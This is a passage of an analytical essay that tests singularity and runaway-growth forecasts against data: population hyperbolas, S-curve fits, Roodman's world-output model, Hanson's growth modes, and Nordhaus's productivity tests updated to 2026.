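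The internet forecast is easier to test. Modis wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 per cent in the United States, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would go from 18 to 33 per cent in the rest of the world within ten years. After that he expected a lull until poorer countries had the infrastructure and education for a new S-curve. In his chapter's abstract, he describes the number of users as no longer growing, although he forecast that the share online in the rest of the world would rise by more than four fifths.

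His reasoning about the rest of the world has a flaw that would be hard to detect in time from any survey of internet use. The rest of the world included Japan and South Korea, where nearly everyone likely to use the internet already did, and India and most of Africa, where use had barely begun. If a third of a region's people live in countries like Japan and South Korea, use climbs quickly towards a third and then slows. An S-curve fitted at that moment will have a ceiling near 33 per cent, even if everyone else comes online in the following decade. The fitted ceiling is too low even though the logistic mechanism has a natural ceiling, which is the whole population.

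### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* notes that an exponential looks the same as the early stages of a logistic curve. In those early stages, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. World population, which Modis calls an exemplary S-curve, shows how large the resulting errors can be.

Modis fitted an S-curve to world population twice. The data from 1900 onwards gave a curve that levels off this century, and in 2006 he put its ceiling at 9 billion. The data from the year 0 to 2000, in fifty-year steps, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700. Steps that long hide the twentieth-century slowdown, so the curve keeps rising. Modis allows an error of 75 per cent either way, but even the lower end, about 440 billion, is nearly fifty times the other ceiling. His margin covers uncertainty in the curve's constants, but not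 the possibility that a single S-curve doesn't describe the whole period.

The larger ceiling also exceeds Modis's own limit of fourteenfold growth. World population was about 6 billion in 2000, so it would have to grow almost 300-fold to reach 1.75 trillion. He says the curve had reached 23 per cent of its ceiling, but 6 billion is only a third of one per cent of 1.75 trillion. Modis reconciles the two fits by suggesting that more S-curves could follow the present one, and cites an estimate by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. This may be right, but Kurzweil makes the same argument about computing.

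Even the modern fit leaves the population ceiling uncertain by billions, despite more than a century of data. Modis gives a population of 2.5 billion in 1950. Bellina and colleagues use 7.79 billion for 2020 and report average growth of 75 million a year from then until 2023. A simple logistic curve that passes through both points and levels off at 9 billion would grow by only about 40 million a year in that period. Matching the observed 75 million requires a ceiling of about 12 billion. Modis's fitted curve starts from a constant base, but adding one does not close the gap. Growth is slowing, as Modis said it would, but at 75 million a year, population would pass 9 billion around 2036.

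For the milestones, Modis produced two S-curves that disagree even more. His direct fit puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. But in the 2006 review he also applied his rule about the knee, which allowed the pace of change to rise by a further factor of just under 100. That put the next milestone 13.4 years after 1995 and led to one every six months by 2020, when the slowdown would begin. Modis found the two estimates "in good agreement considering the crudeness of the methods", although only the second predicts any milestones in the 2020s.

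Fitted singular dates are no more stable. Bellina and colleagues repeat a calculation from the 1960 paper that first fitted a hyperbola to world population. With the data available in 800, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years. Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have expected it in 30 years. The choice of period matters as much as the choice of curve. This lends some support to the claim in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that prominent debates about the future of AI are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. Fisher and Severini call such disagreements subjective, but that goes too far for population, because another twenty years of population data will rule out some of the ceilings.

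### What a mechanism adds to a fitted curve

A fitted curve describes how a quantity grew, while a mechanism also gives a reason that people can check separately and may show what would stop the growth. The combinatorial model of Bellina and colleagues proposes such a mechanism for milestones. Three elements allow seven combinations (three single elements, three pairs and one triple), and M elements allow 2^M − 1. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model weights each combination of i elements by α^i, with α between 0 and 1. The weights add up to (1 + α)^M − 1, so each new element multiplies the pace by about 1 + α.

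If time runs continuously, the pace ρ then follows

dρ/dt = βρ²

where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. This is the simple hyperbola. The total stays finite at every date only if time moves in fixed steps, as in the original version of the model.

Replacing continuous time with discrete steps makes less practical difference than it seems to. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows each year by 1 per cent of its square. In continuous time it becomes infinite in year 100. In yearly steps it reaches about 30 in year 100, about 400 in year 105 and about 3 × 10²³ in year 110. The steps keep the quantity finite but don't prevent runaway growth. That would take a real limit, such as a shortage of resources, and the model has none.

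Bellina and colleagues also forecast milestones with a discrete model, which steps from one event to the next. Its intervals are 45, 30 and 20 years, which puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065. The continuous curve becomes infinite between those two dates, in 2058, so they conclude that the discrete model continues past the singular date. All of these dates are 20 years too late, because Bellina and colleagues count the ages on Modis's list back from 2020, whereas he counted from 2000. The corrected milestones fall in 2025 and 2045, and the corrected singular date is 2038, with an error of about 18 years either way. Modis now gives 2023 for AI, which is close to the corrected 2025.

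Their conclusion does not hold for this rule. Each interval is about two thirds as long as the one before, so the dates still converge after the correction, in 2083. Moving from event to event postpones the infinity by 45 years, and only the version with fixed time steps avoids it.

The model does count against a common view that a singular date marks roughly when change will slow down. Korotayev holds this view, but Bellina and colleagues reply that their equations contain no limiting factor, so the date at which a formula becomes infinite cannot be used to predict when a limit will take effect. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, like Sandberg, compares such infinities to those in physics. His *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) adds that they indicate only that new regularities will set in. They do not show that an S-curve will replace the hyperbola.

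US patents show how the same mechanism can lead to ordinary exponential growth. The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses, and Bellina and colleagues treat a patent as a combination of codes. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially with time and the model has no singular date. The feedback is much weaker for patents than in the milestone model, where every new milestone immediately becomes an ingredient for others. By 2020, it took about 821 patents to add one new code.

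Other models avoid the explosion by letting old inventions go out of use, so the stock of useful ingredients grows more slowly than the stock of inventions. In both cases, the shape of the curve depends on how fast new results become material for further ones. Researchers can measure that rate in a particular field without waiting for the totals to show a ceiling or a singular date.

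## Population and world output as a test of runaway growth

World population is a good test case for hyperbolic growth, because it followed a hyperbola for centuries and the date when that hyperbola becomes infinite has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had stopped accelerating long before that day, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported.

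### The 1960 equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can act together against nature, so a larger population may cope better than a small one and grow faster. If N is the population and a₀ and k are constants, their assumption is

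dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant. The growth rate is k divided by the years left until t*. The best fit gave t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so the equation is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The population estimates ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s and typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. The date's margin of error was five and a half years, too wide for the exact day to be taken seriously.

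Under the paper's formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time remaining (the paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but the formula gives 0.50). Counting from 1960, the next three doublings should have taken about 34, 17 and 8 years. The first actually took about 39 years, and the second is not yet complete.

The predictions that Bellina and colleagues attribute to Charlemagne and Napoleon come from this paper. It gives 300 years for Charlemagne, 110 for Elizabeth I and 30 for Napoleon as margins of error around 2026, not as the time each ruler would have expected to wait. By these figures, the predicted date stayed the same while the margin of error shrank as evidence accumulated, as it should if growth is really hyperbolic. The paper doesn't show the calculations.

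### The growth rate failed before the level

The table compares the equation with the United Nations' 2019 estimates. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the following ten years.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.03 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.70 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.46 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
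| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.14 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | | |

For thirty years the equation predicted population well and, if anything, underestimated it. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Actual and predicted population were so close in those years that the choice of population series could determine which was higher.

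Population growth fell below the rate required by the equation in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before population itself fell below the predicted level. Growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the equation required only 1.7 per cent, and then began to fall. The equation required 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 2.7 per cent in 1990.

The delay occurred because population was already 13 per cent above the equation's prediction in 1970. Growth then fell short of the prediction year after year, but the total stayed above it until the shortfalls had cancelled that lead. In 1990 the equation was still 6 per cent too low, so an observer who checked only the total might have concluded that population was running ahead of schedule, although the acceleration had ended two decades earlier.

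This is a strong argument for testing the singularity forecast with growth rates rather than levels. A level reflects all past growth, so it can stay near a curve long after the process behind the curve has changed. Critics and defenders can both make the mistake of judging acceleration by levels, but an economy or a stock of technology that is still "on trend" in size may no longer be accelerating.

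In a simple hyperbola, the time left until t*, when the curve reaches infinity, is 1 divided by the growth rate, so growth of 2.1 per cent in 1968 put t* 48 years later, in 2016. The average rate of the 1980s put it at about 2040, and that of the 2010s at about 2105. If the hyperbola had continued, t* would have stayed the same. Under exponential growth it would have moved one year later each year, but it moved almost twice as fast because the growth rate was falling.

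Growth rates are harder to measure than levels, though. If one count is 1 per cent too high and another, ten years later, is 1 per cent too low, the growth rate between them will be 0.2 percentage points too low. An error of this size hardly mattered in the 1980s, because the actual rate was 0.6 points below the required one. For earlier centuries, the errors can be larger than the rate itself.

The forecast is too high even allowing for the margin of error in the 1960 fit. Moving the singular date to the middle of 2032, the late end of the range, without changing the other constants gives about 15 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real number.

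### More people, more ideas

The curve fits for two thousand years and then fails within two decades. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for the long fit in a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC. In his account, each person has some chance of making a discovery, so more people make more discoveries. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a tool. Better technology then feeds more people, who make more discoveries.

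The hyperbola follows in a few steps. Suppose output depends on technology A and population P, on a fixed amount of land:

1. Output is A × P^α, with α below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
2. Before modern times, population grew until income per person was back at subsistence. That makes P proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is two thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better supports 3 per cent more people.
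3. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
4. So population also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which gives dP/dt = cP², the equation of the simple hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate rose with the 1.22 power of population, with a standard error of 0.11, compared with a power of 1.01 in the 1960 equation.

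Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on the global curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when contact resumed. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking, which puts the Old World first, then the Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia, and last Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. This order matches the prediction, but it covers only four regions, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

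Falling birth rates broke the loop at the second step, so higher output no longer led to more people. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. If he is right, the technology that the loop produced also ended it. No one could have predicted this change from the population figures up to 1958 alone.

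Limits on human reproduction would have ended the hyperbolic trend soon afterwards in any case. If every woman raised six children to adulthood, population would triple each generation, or grow by 4.5 per cent a year with generations of 25 years. From about 2004 onwards, the equation required faster growth than that. Population therefore could not have followed a hyperbola all the way to its singular date.

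Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a social control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" as a remedy. It would have required cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly below that. The population has kept growing, partly because people live longer. The UN currently projects that it will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

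Bellina and colleagues warn against equating the population curve with the milestone hyperbolas, which end in 2027 and 2029. A hyperbola describes the rate of milestones but the total size of the population, and their population model counts only pairs of people, not combinations of every size. Similar end dates don't show that one process produces both trends, so the failure of the population curve doesn't mean the milestone hyperbolas have failed too.

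### World output without the population loop

Economic growth can keep accelerating when births fall, because rich societies can put output into research instead of children, and research can raise output further. David Roodman, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrates this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Each generation, all four grow by an amount equal to the economy's output. If technology stayed at one unit, output would double each generation, which is exponential growth. Because technology grows too, output rises from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764.

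Economists long avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman argues that this assumption produces the steady growth. If technology and every other input depend on output, his equations generally lead to explosion or collapse.

Falling returns to research do not necessarily prevent runaway growth. In Roodman's illustrative economy, stagnation is unstable unless doubling technology cuts the advance from a given research budget to about one five-hundredth of what it was. From US data for 1930 to 2015, he estimates that the advance falls to about one eighth. This threshold assumes that fixed natural resources account for a tenth of production. If they accounted for more than a quarter, his condition would no longer show that stagnation is unstable in an economy with the US figure.

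To compare the theory with history, he estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model makes the growth rate depend on output y:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s sets the speed, δ allows for decay, such as machines wearing out, and B measures how strongly growth rises with size. B equals φ − 1, where φ is from Sandberg's equation, so any B above 0 gives a singular date if there are no shocks or decay. Roodman's best estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

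The shocks are the main novelty because their effects carry forward. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and so its later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories, output explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Real history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations. Starting from actual output in 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and its probability that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

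### How far recent growth falls short

Roodman also fitted the model to the data before each date and calculated where the next observed value fell in the model's predicted distribution. If the model were right, the resulting percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, three consecutive values, for output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, were above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 are all at low percentiles. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been "slower and steadier" than the model predicts.

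Runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the model is missing something, not just that history is noisy. The forecast of 2047 is therefore much less certain than its margin of plus or minus 16 years implies, because that margin assumes the model has the right form. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure is also less certain because it relies on the same assumption.

The curve that Roodman draws through the data shows the shortfall in plainer numbers. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, in 1990 dollars, and these two values determine the rest:

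| | Curve ending in 2047 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2000 | $31 trillion | $37 trillion |
| Output in 2019 | $79 trillion | $74 trillion |
| Average yearly growth, 2000 to 2019 | 5.0% | 3.7% |

World output in 2019 was in a similar position to world population in the early 1990s. Its level was still close to the curve, but its growth rate was already well below what the curve requires, which is 6.4 per cent a year in 2019 and about 9 per cent at the end of 2026. Output was above the curve in 2000 and slightly below it in 2019. The level matches so closely partly because the fit that produced the date of 2047 included the 2019 figure.

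The forecast also implies that growth will soon rise sharply. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of yearly growth of 30 per cent or more by 2043. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen extrapolates hyperbolic growth in innovation and puts the singularity around 2040. If these forecasts are right, growth should be clearly rising well before those dates.

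Davidson offers an explanation for why growth hasn't risen since 1880. In the models he finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, and the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth constant. These models still allow runaway growth if more output leads to more people. Some readers of these debates add that machines able to do research could take the place of those additional people, so that more output would again lead to faster growth. That is a claim about future machines, and the figures up to 2019 support only the part of the argument about slower growth.

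### Did the acceleration end in 1960?

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) explicitly links the two slowdowns. It plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. From antiquity to the mid-twentieth century, the doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stop falling around 1960. Alexander's explanation is that population stopped growing hyperbolically at that time, and in Kremer's loop, technology depends on people and productivity depends on technology.

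A commenter objected to the graph's horizontal axis, which shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. If the axis counts back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points bunch together and a straight line passes close to all of them. The choice of zero causes the same problem on Kurzweil's milestone chart. Alexander replied with a version by Paul Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date, which still shows the break.

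That version is the better test because it doesn't need a singularity date. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to rise with the size of the economy in any year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the older data this way and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so with Roodman's B of 0.55 the growth rate should have risen by nearly half over that period.

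The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Alexander describes growth since 1960 as a constant 2 per cent a year, but world output grew almost twice as fast between 2000 and 2019. The figure better fits income per person in a rich country, which was growing steadily long before 1960. Roodman puts average growth in the United States at 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If population drives technology directly, two centuries of steady income growth are hard to reconcile with a fourfold drop in population growth. One possible explanation is that ideas spread across borders, so technology depends on world population. Another is that a growing share of people worked in research, which could offset slower population growth for a time.

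### What anyone knows about ancient growth

The argument so far depends on the old figures being accurate. Ben Garfinkel questioned them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), a review of the evidence on growth before modern times. He examined the hypothesis that, until the twentieth century, the economic growth rate was roughly proportional to output. He doubts that a single equation with constant parameters could describe ten thousand years of varied history, and he thinks the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

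The size of the errors supports him. Suppose that population grew by 0.1 per cent a year in a medieval century, or about 10 per cent in total. If the estimates at the start and end could each be off by 10 per cent, the true change over the century could be anything from a decline to a rise of a third. A test of growth rates therefore works well for 1980 but hardly at all for 1180, so the earlier acceleration that modern growth is supposed to continue rests on guesses.

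Estimates of world output before about 1800 add little evidence of hyperbolic growth beyond what the population estimates already provide. Most people lived near subsistence, so the output estimates are mainly population figures multiplied by a small income per head. Roodman's series, for example, starts with 4 million people at $400 each.

The 1960 equation gives about 16 million people for 10,000 BC, four times Roodman's starting figure. If his figure is roughly right, population must have grown faster on average between then and the time of Christ than the equation predicts. Population estimates also tend to show faster growth in the last few millennia BC than in the first thousand years AD, whereas a single hyperbola requires growth to keep speeding up. These departures from the hyperbola are almost invisible on a graph because the rise of the last three centuries is so large.

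Roodman replied in the comments under Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model. A singularity requires only that B be above 0, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 meets that condition. He also wanted critics to specify the random error they assume, since any curve fits any data if the errors can be whatever the curve doesn't explain. Both points are fair, but a precise error model doesn't improve the population estimates for the Middle Ages. Roodman himself wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and singled out Garfinkel's radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

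Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position, calling the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems right for the broad claim that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age. Nobody in the debate disputes that claim, but there is disagreement about how growth got faster. Besides the hyperbola, Garfinkel lists a series of exponentials, a series of S-curves, and, in his view the most likely of these, irregular growth in each era below some rough upper limit.

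### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (2000) modeled world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and growth rate. One represents the era of hunting and toolmaking, and later ones represent farming and industry. He wanted to know whether investors could be right to pay very high prices for shares, so he used the long history of growth to judge the chance of a sudden change.

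When an economy is the sum of parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part is too small to notice for most of history. It then overtakes the rest within a few of its own doublings, and the whole economy grows at that part's rate until an even faster one takes over.

A steady growth rate today is therefore no evidence against a later jump. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, except for a new activity that makes up a millionth of it and grows by 40 per cent a year. Overall growth rises to only 2.1 per cent after 24 years, so a test of growth rates during that period would not detect the change. Growth reaches 3.7 per cent after 34 years and 22 per cent after 44, when the new activity is larger than the rest of the economy.

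Hanson used the spacing and speed of past modes to project when the next might come and how fast it would be. He wrote that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". Roodman reports the projected doubling time as days or weeks. He adds that if each mode gives way to a faster one after fewer and fewer years, the series can itself converge on a singular date. Hanson's model is therefore less at odds with a singularity than with a smooth approach to one.

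The evidence for the next mode is thin, because two past changes, to farming and then to industry, cannot show that there will be a third. The sum of exponentials also needs a starting size and a growth rate for every mode, whereas the hyperbola needs only a few constants for all of history. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit the fluctuations more closely whether or not it is right. Roodman adds that no simple theory yet explains why growth should come in such episodes, and taken literally, the sum implies that modern industrial growth was already under way, at an imperceptible size, among our ape-like ancestors.

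### Evidence that would separate the two models

The plain hyperbola has already failed for population, and world output is falling behind it. It could still hold if the last half-century was a pause. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and says it is hard to know whether this one is permanent. Those who argue for a pause should say how long it can last, since otherwise no growth rate would ever count as evidence against them.

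Among historical data, better figures for the farming era would help most. World population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 600 million in 1700. Under Kremer's version of the hyperbola, the growth rate should have risen about 150-fold over that period, while in Hanson's model it stays roughly constant once farming dominates. Even poor data would be enough to distinguish a 150-fold rise from no rise, provided they covered many regions separately. Regional data matter because different places took up farming at different times, and many sudden jumps can add up to a smooth global curve.

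If growth accelerates again, the two models predict different transitions. In the hyperbolic model, with Roodman's B of 0.55, output has to grow about 3.5-fold each time the growth rate doubles. When a new growth mode takes over, the growth rate can double while output hardly changes. In the example above, the growth rate rose from 2.1 to 3.7 per cent while output grew by about a quarter. In the hyperbolic model, output would have had to almost triple for the same rise. A few years of good statistics would be enough to tell the two apart.

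Total output also gives little early warning of a new mode. A commenter on Garfinkel's post imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up 10 per cent of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later about 10. Someone measuring that part separately could have seen how fast it was growing long before then, but not whether it would keep up that pace as it got larger. Many industries grow very fast while small and then level off, and only the rare one that doesn't could start a new mode.

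## What productivity and innovation data show

Estimates of world output before 1800 are mostly guesses, but US statisticians have measured productivity, wages and investment in detail since the 1940s. These data allow a cleaner test of the rate of change, because nobody has to decide which events count as milestones. The best-known tests of this kind come from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he modelled an economy in which cheap computing leads to runaway growth, worked out what people would observe beforehand, and looked for those signs in US data.

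### How cheap computing could speed up an economy

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. Nordhaus argues that this need not affect economic growth, because people cannot eat electronic output and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers switch to information as it gets cheaper. If its relative price falls by 1 per cent, they buy σ per cent more of it relative to other things. When σ is above 1, information takes a growing share of spending and raises growth across the whole economy. When σ is below 1, that share shrinks, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually has little effect on economic growth.

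In the production side of the model, output Y comes from labour L and information capital K, whose productivity A rises at a constant rate h:

Y = F(AK, L)

If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, until capital produces nearly everything, including more capital. Ignoring depreciation, output then grows at the rate h + sY/K, where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Y/K rises at the rate h, so the growth rate keeps increasing exponentially. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

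Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but the curve is a double exponential like Kurzweil's, so output never becomes infinite at a finite date. A related model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) produces infinite output in finite time. Productivity in that model depends on data that the economy accumulates as it produces, so data and capital increase each other, whereas productivity (A) in Nordhaus's model grows at a rate set outside the model.

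Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, h at 10 per cent a year and σ at 1.25 to see how long the process might take. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages also rose extremely fast, although labour's share of income shrank. Growth passed 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reached 80 per cent.

### Five failures and two slow passes

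Nordhaus tested one prediction about consumer spending and six about production:

| Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Slight drift the other way, which takes about 0.1 points a year off consumption growth | Fail |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, slightly less after 1990 | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Pass |
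| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fail |
| Capital rises relative to output | It fell in all three periods | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Pass |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8%, 2.0%, then 1.1% a year | Fail |

Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. The figures for information capital cover information equipment, software, research and other intellectual property.

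Neither of the tests that the singularity hypothesis passed in Nordhaus's study suggests an early singularity. If capital's share of income kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock, and over four fifths of the rise in its share since 1960 came before 1990. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near", but he called this conclusion tentative and recommended repeating the tests as new data arrived.

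The evidence is less one-sided than five negative tests and two positive ones suggest. Productivity growth and wage growth are nearly the same test, because wages tend to follow productivity. The capital-output test is also doubtful. Once capital produces almost all output in Nordhaus's model, output is a fixed multiple of quality-adjusted capital, so their ratio stops rising. The two positive results came from the two tests that he considered largely immune to errors in measuring prices.

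In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant objected that it relied on a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model. They also doubted that physical capital would keep growing slowly while information capital took over. Robots and factories could multiply too, in which case information's share of capital might never approach 100 per cent, even during runaway growth.

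The projected dates also assume that σ stays the same. Better machines could raise σ by replacing people in work where they now only assist them. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), has a revised list of tests, which includes whether capital can readily replace labour. While revising the paper, Nordhaus found that estimates of σ for the whole economy cluster around 1, the value at which the model produces steady growth. The data are therefore weak evidence about σ, the quantity that most affects the outcome.

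### The same series in 2026

Output per hour in US business rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. Productivity grew faster still around 2000.

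Labour's share of business output has fallen to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47 per cent for capital and other income. At the rates Nordhaus measured, capital's share would take another 70 to 79 years to reach 80 per cent, so his estimate of about 2100 has hardly changed. To reach 80 per cent by 2045, it would have to rise by 1.7 points a year, around four times as fast as he measured.

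Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats the exercise every month with 12 indicators. The lab kept three of the six tests in the 2021 paper and added others, including interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild, six as neutral and none as contradictory, and found "no decisive evidence". Total output, multifactor productivity and output per hour were all neutral. An earlier version had also rated interest rates neutral, so the only change was towards transformation.

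The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level, and simulates how far the series might drift by chance. It counts anything at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations as "strong" evidence, so a series that has kept rising at its old speed can qualify. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private capital, fit this description. They show that an old trend has continued, but the rate test is meant to detect whether it has sped up.

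One of the added indicators comes closer to the mechanism behind runaway growth. It traces each dollar spent on a product through the supply chain to find how much goes to capital and how much to labour. If capital's share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making the product and all its inputs without human work. For electronics, capital's share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

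Computing may explain little of the recent improvement in productivity. The Economist (2026) found that productivity in the American information industry grew by about 6 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, no faster than in the two decades before. The industry's share of output stayed between 5.3 and 5.5 per cent, so its fast growth did not count for more in the total. This fits the pattern Nordhaus described, in which one sector grows rapidly without raising growth in the wider economy. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), is more optimistic. He infers that AI has contributed a lot, because output in information and communication technology rose while employment there fell. Both views can be right if the gains are recent and still confined to a few industries.

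Kurzweil's own economic forecast has fared worse. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 per cent a year and that its long-term growth rate would follow a double exponential. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, finds that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

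### How much growth the statistics could be missing

Kurzweil acknowledged the weak productivity figures in his 2024 book and blamed the way statisticians measure output. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the computer he used as a student, which cost $3.1 million in 1963, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. Free services add even less. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion in advertising revenue.

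The objection is sound in principle, because statisticians understate real output when they overstate the price of an improved product, and they count free services as worth nothing. Nordhaus examined the size of the error in 2015. Businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in the United States, and if it makes an airline more efficient, the gain shows up in the airline's productivity. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Even if statisticians underestimated productivity growth for those products by 10 points a year, a figure he thought was surely too high, the error for the whole economy would be small.

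He put it at 0.025 points a year, but the correct figure is 0.25, a tenth of 2.5 per cent. He also estimated the unmeasured value of free internet services at $135 billion, or 0.04 points of growth a year. His stated assumptions (half an hour of personal use a day, worth $9 an hour, for 245 million adults) give about $400 billion, or 0.11 points. With both corrections, the statistics could be missing up to 0.36 points of growth a year. That would matter to anyone explaining the productivity slowdown, but it is far smaller than the growth a singularity would produce.

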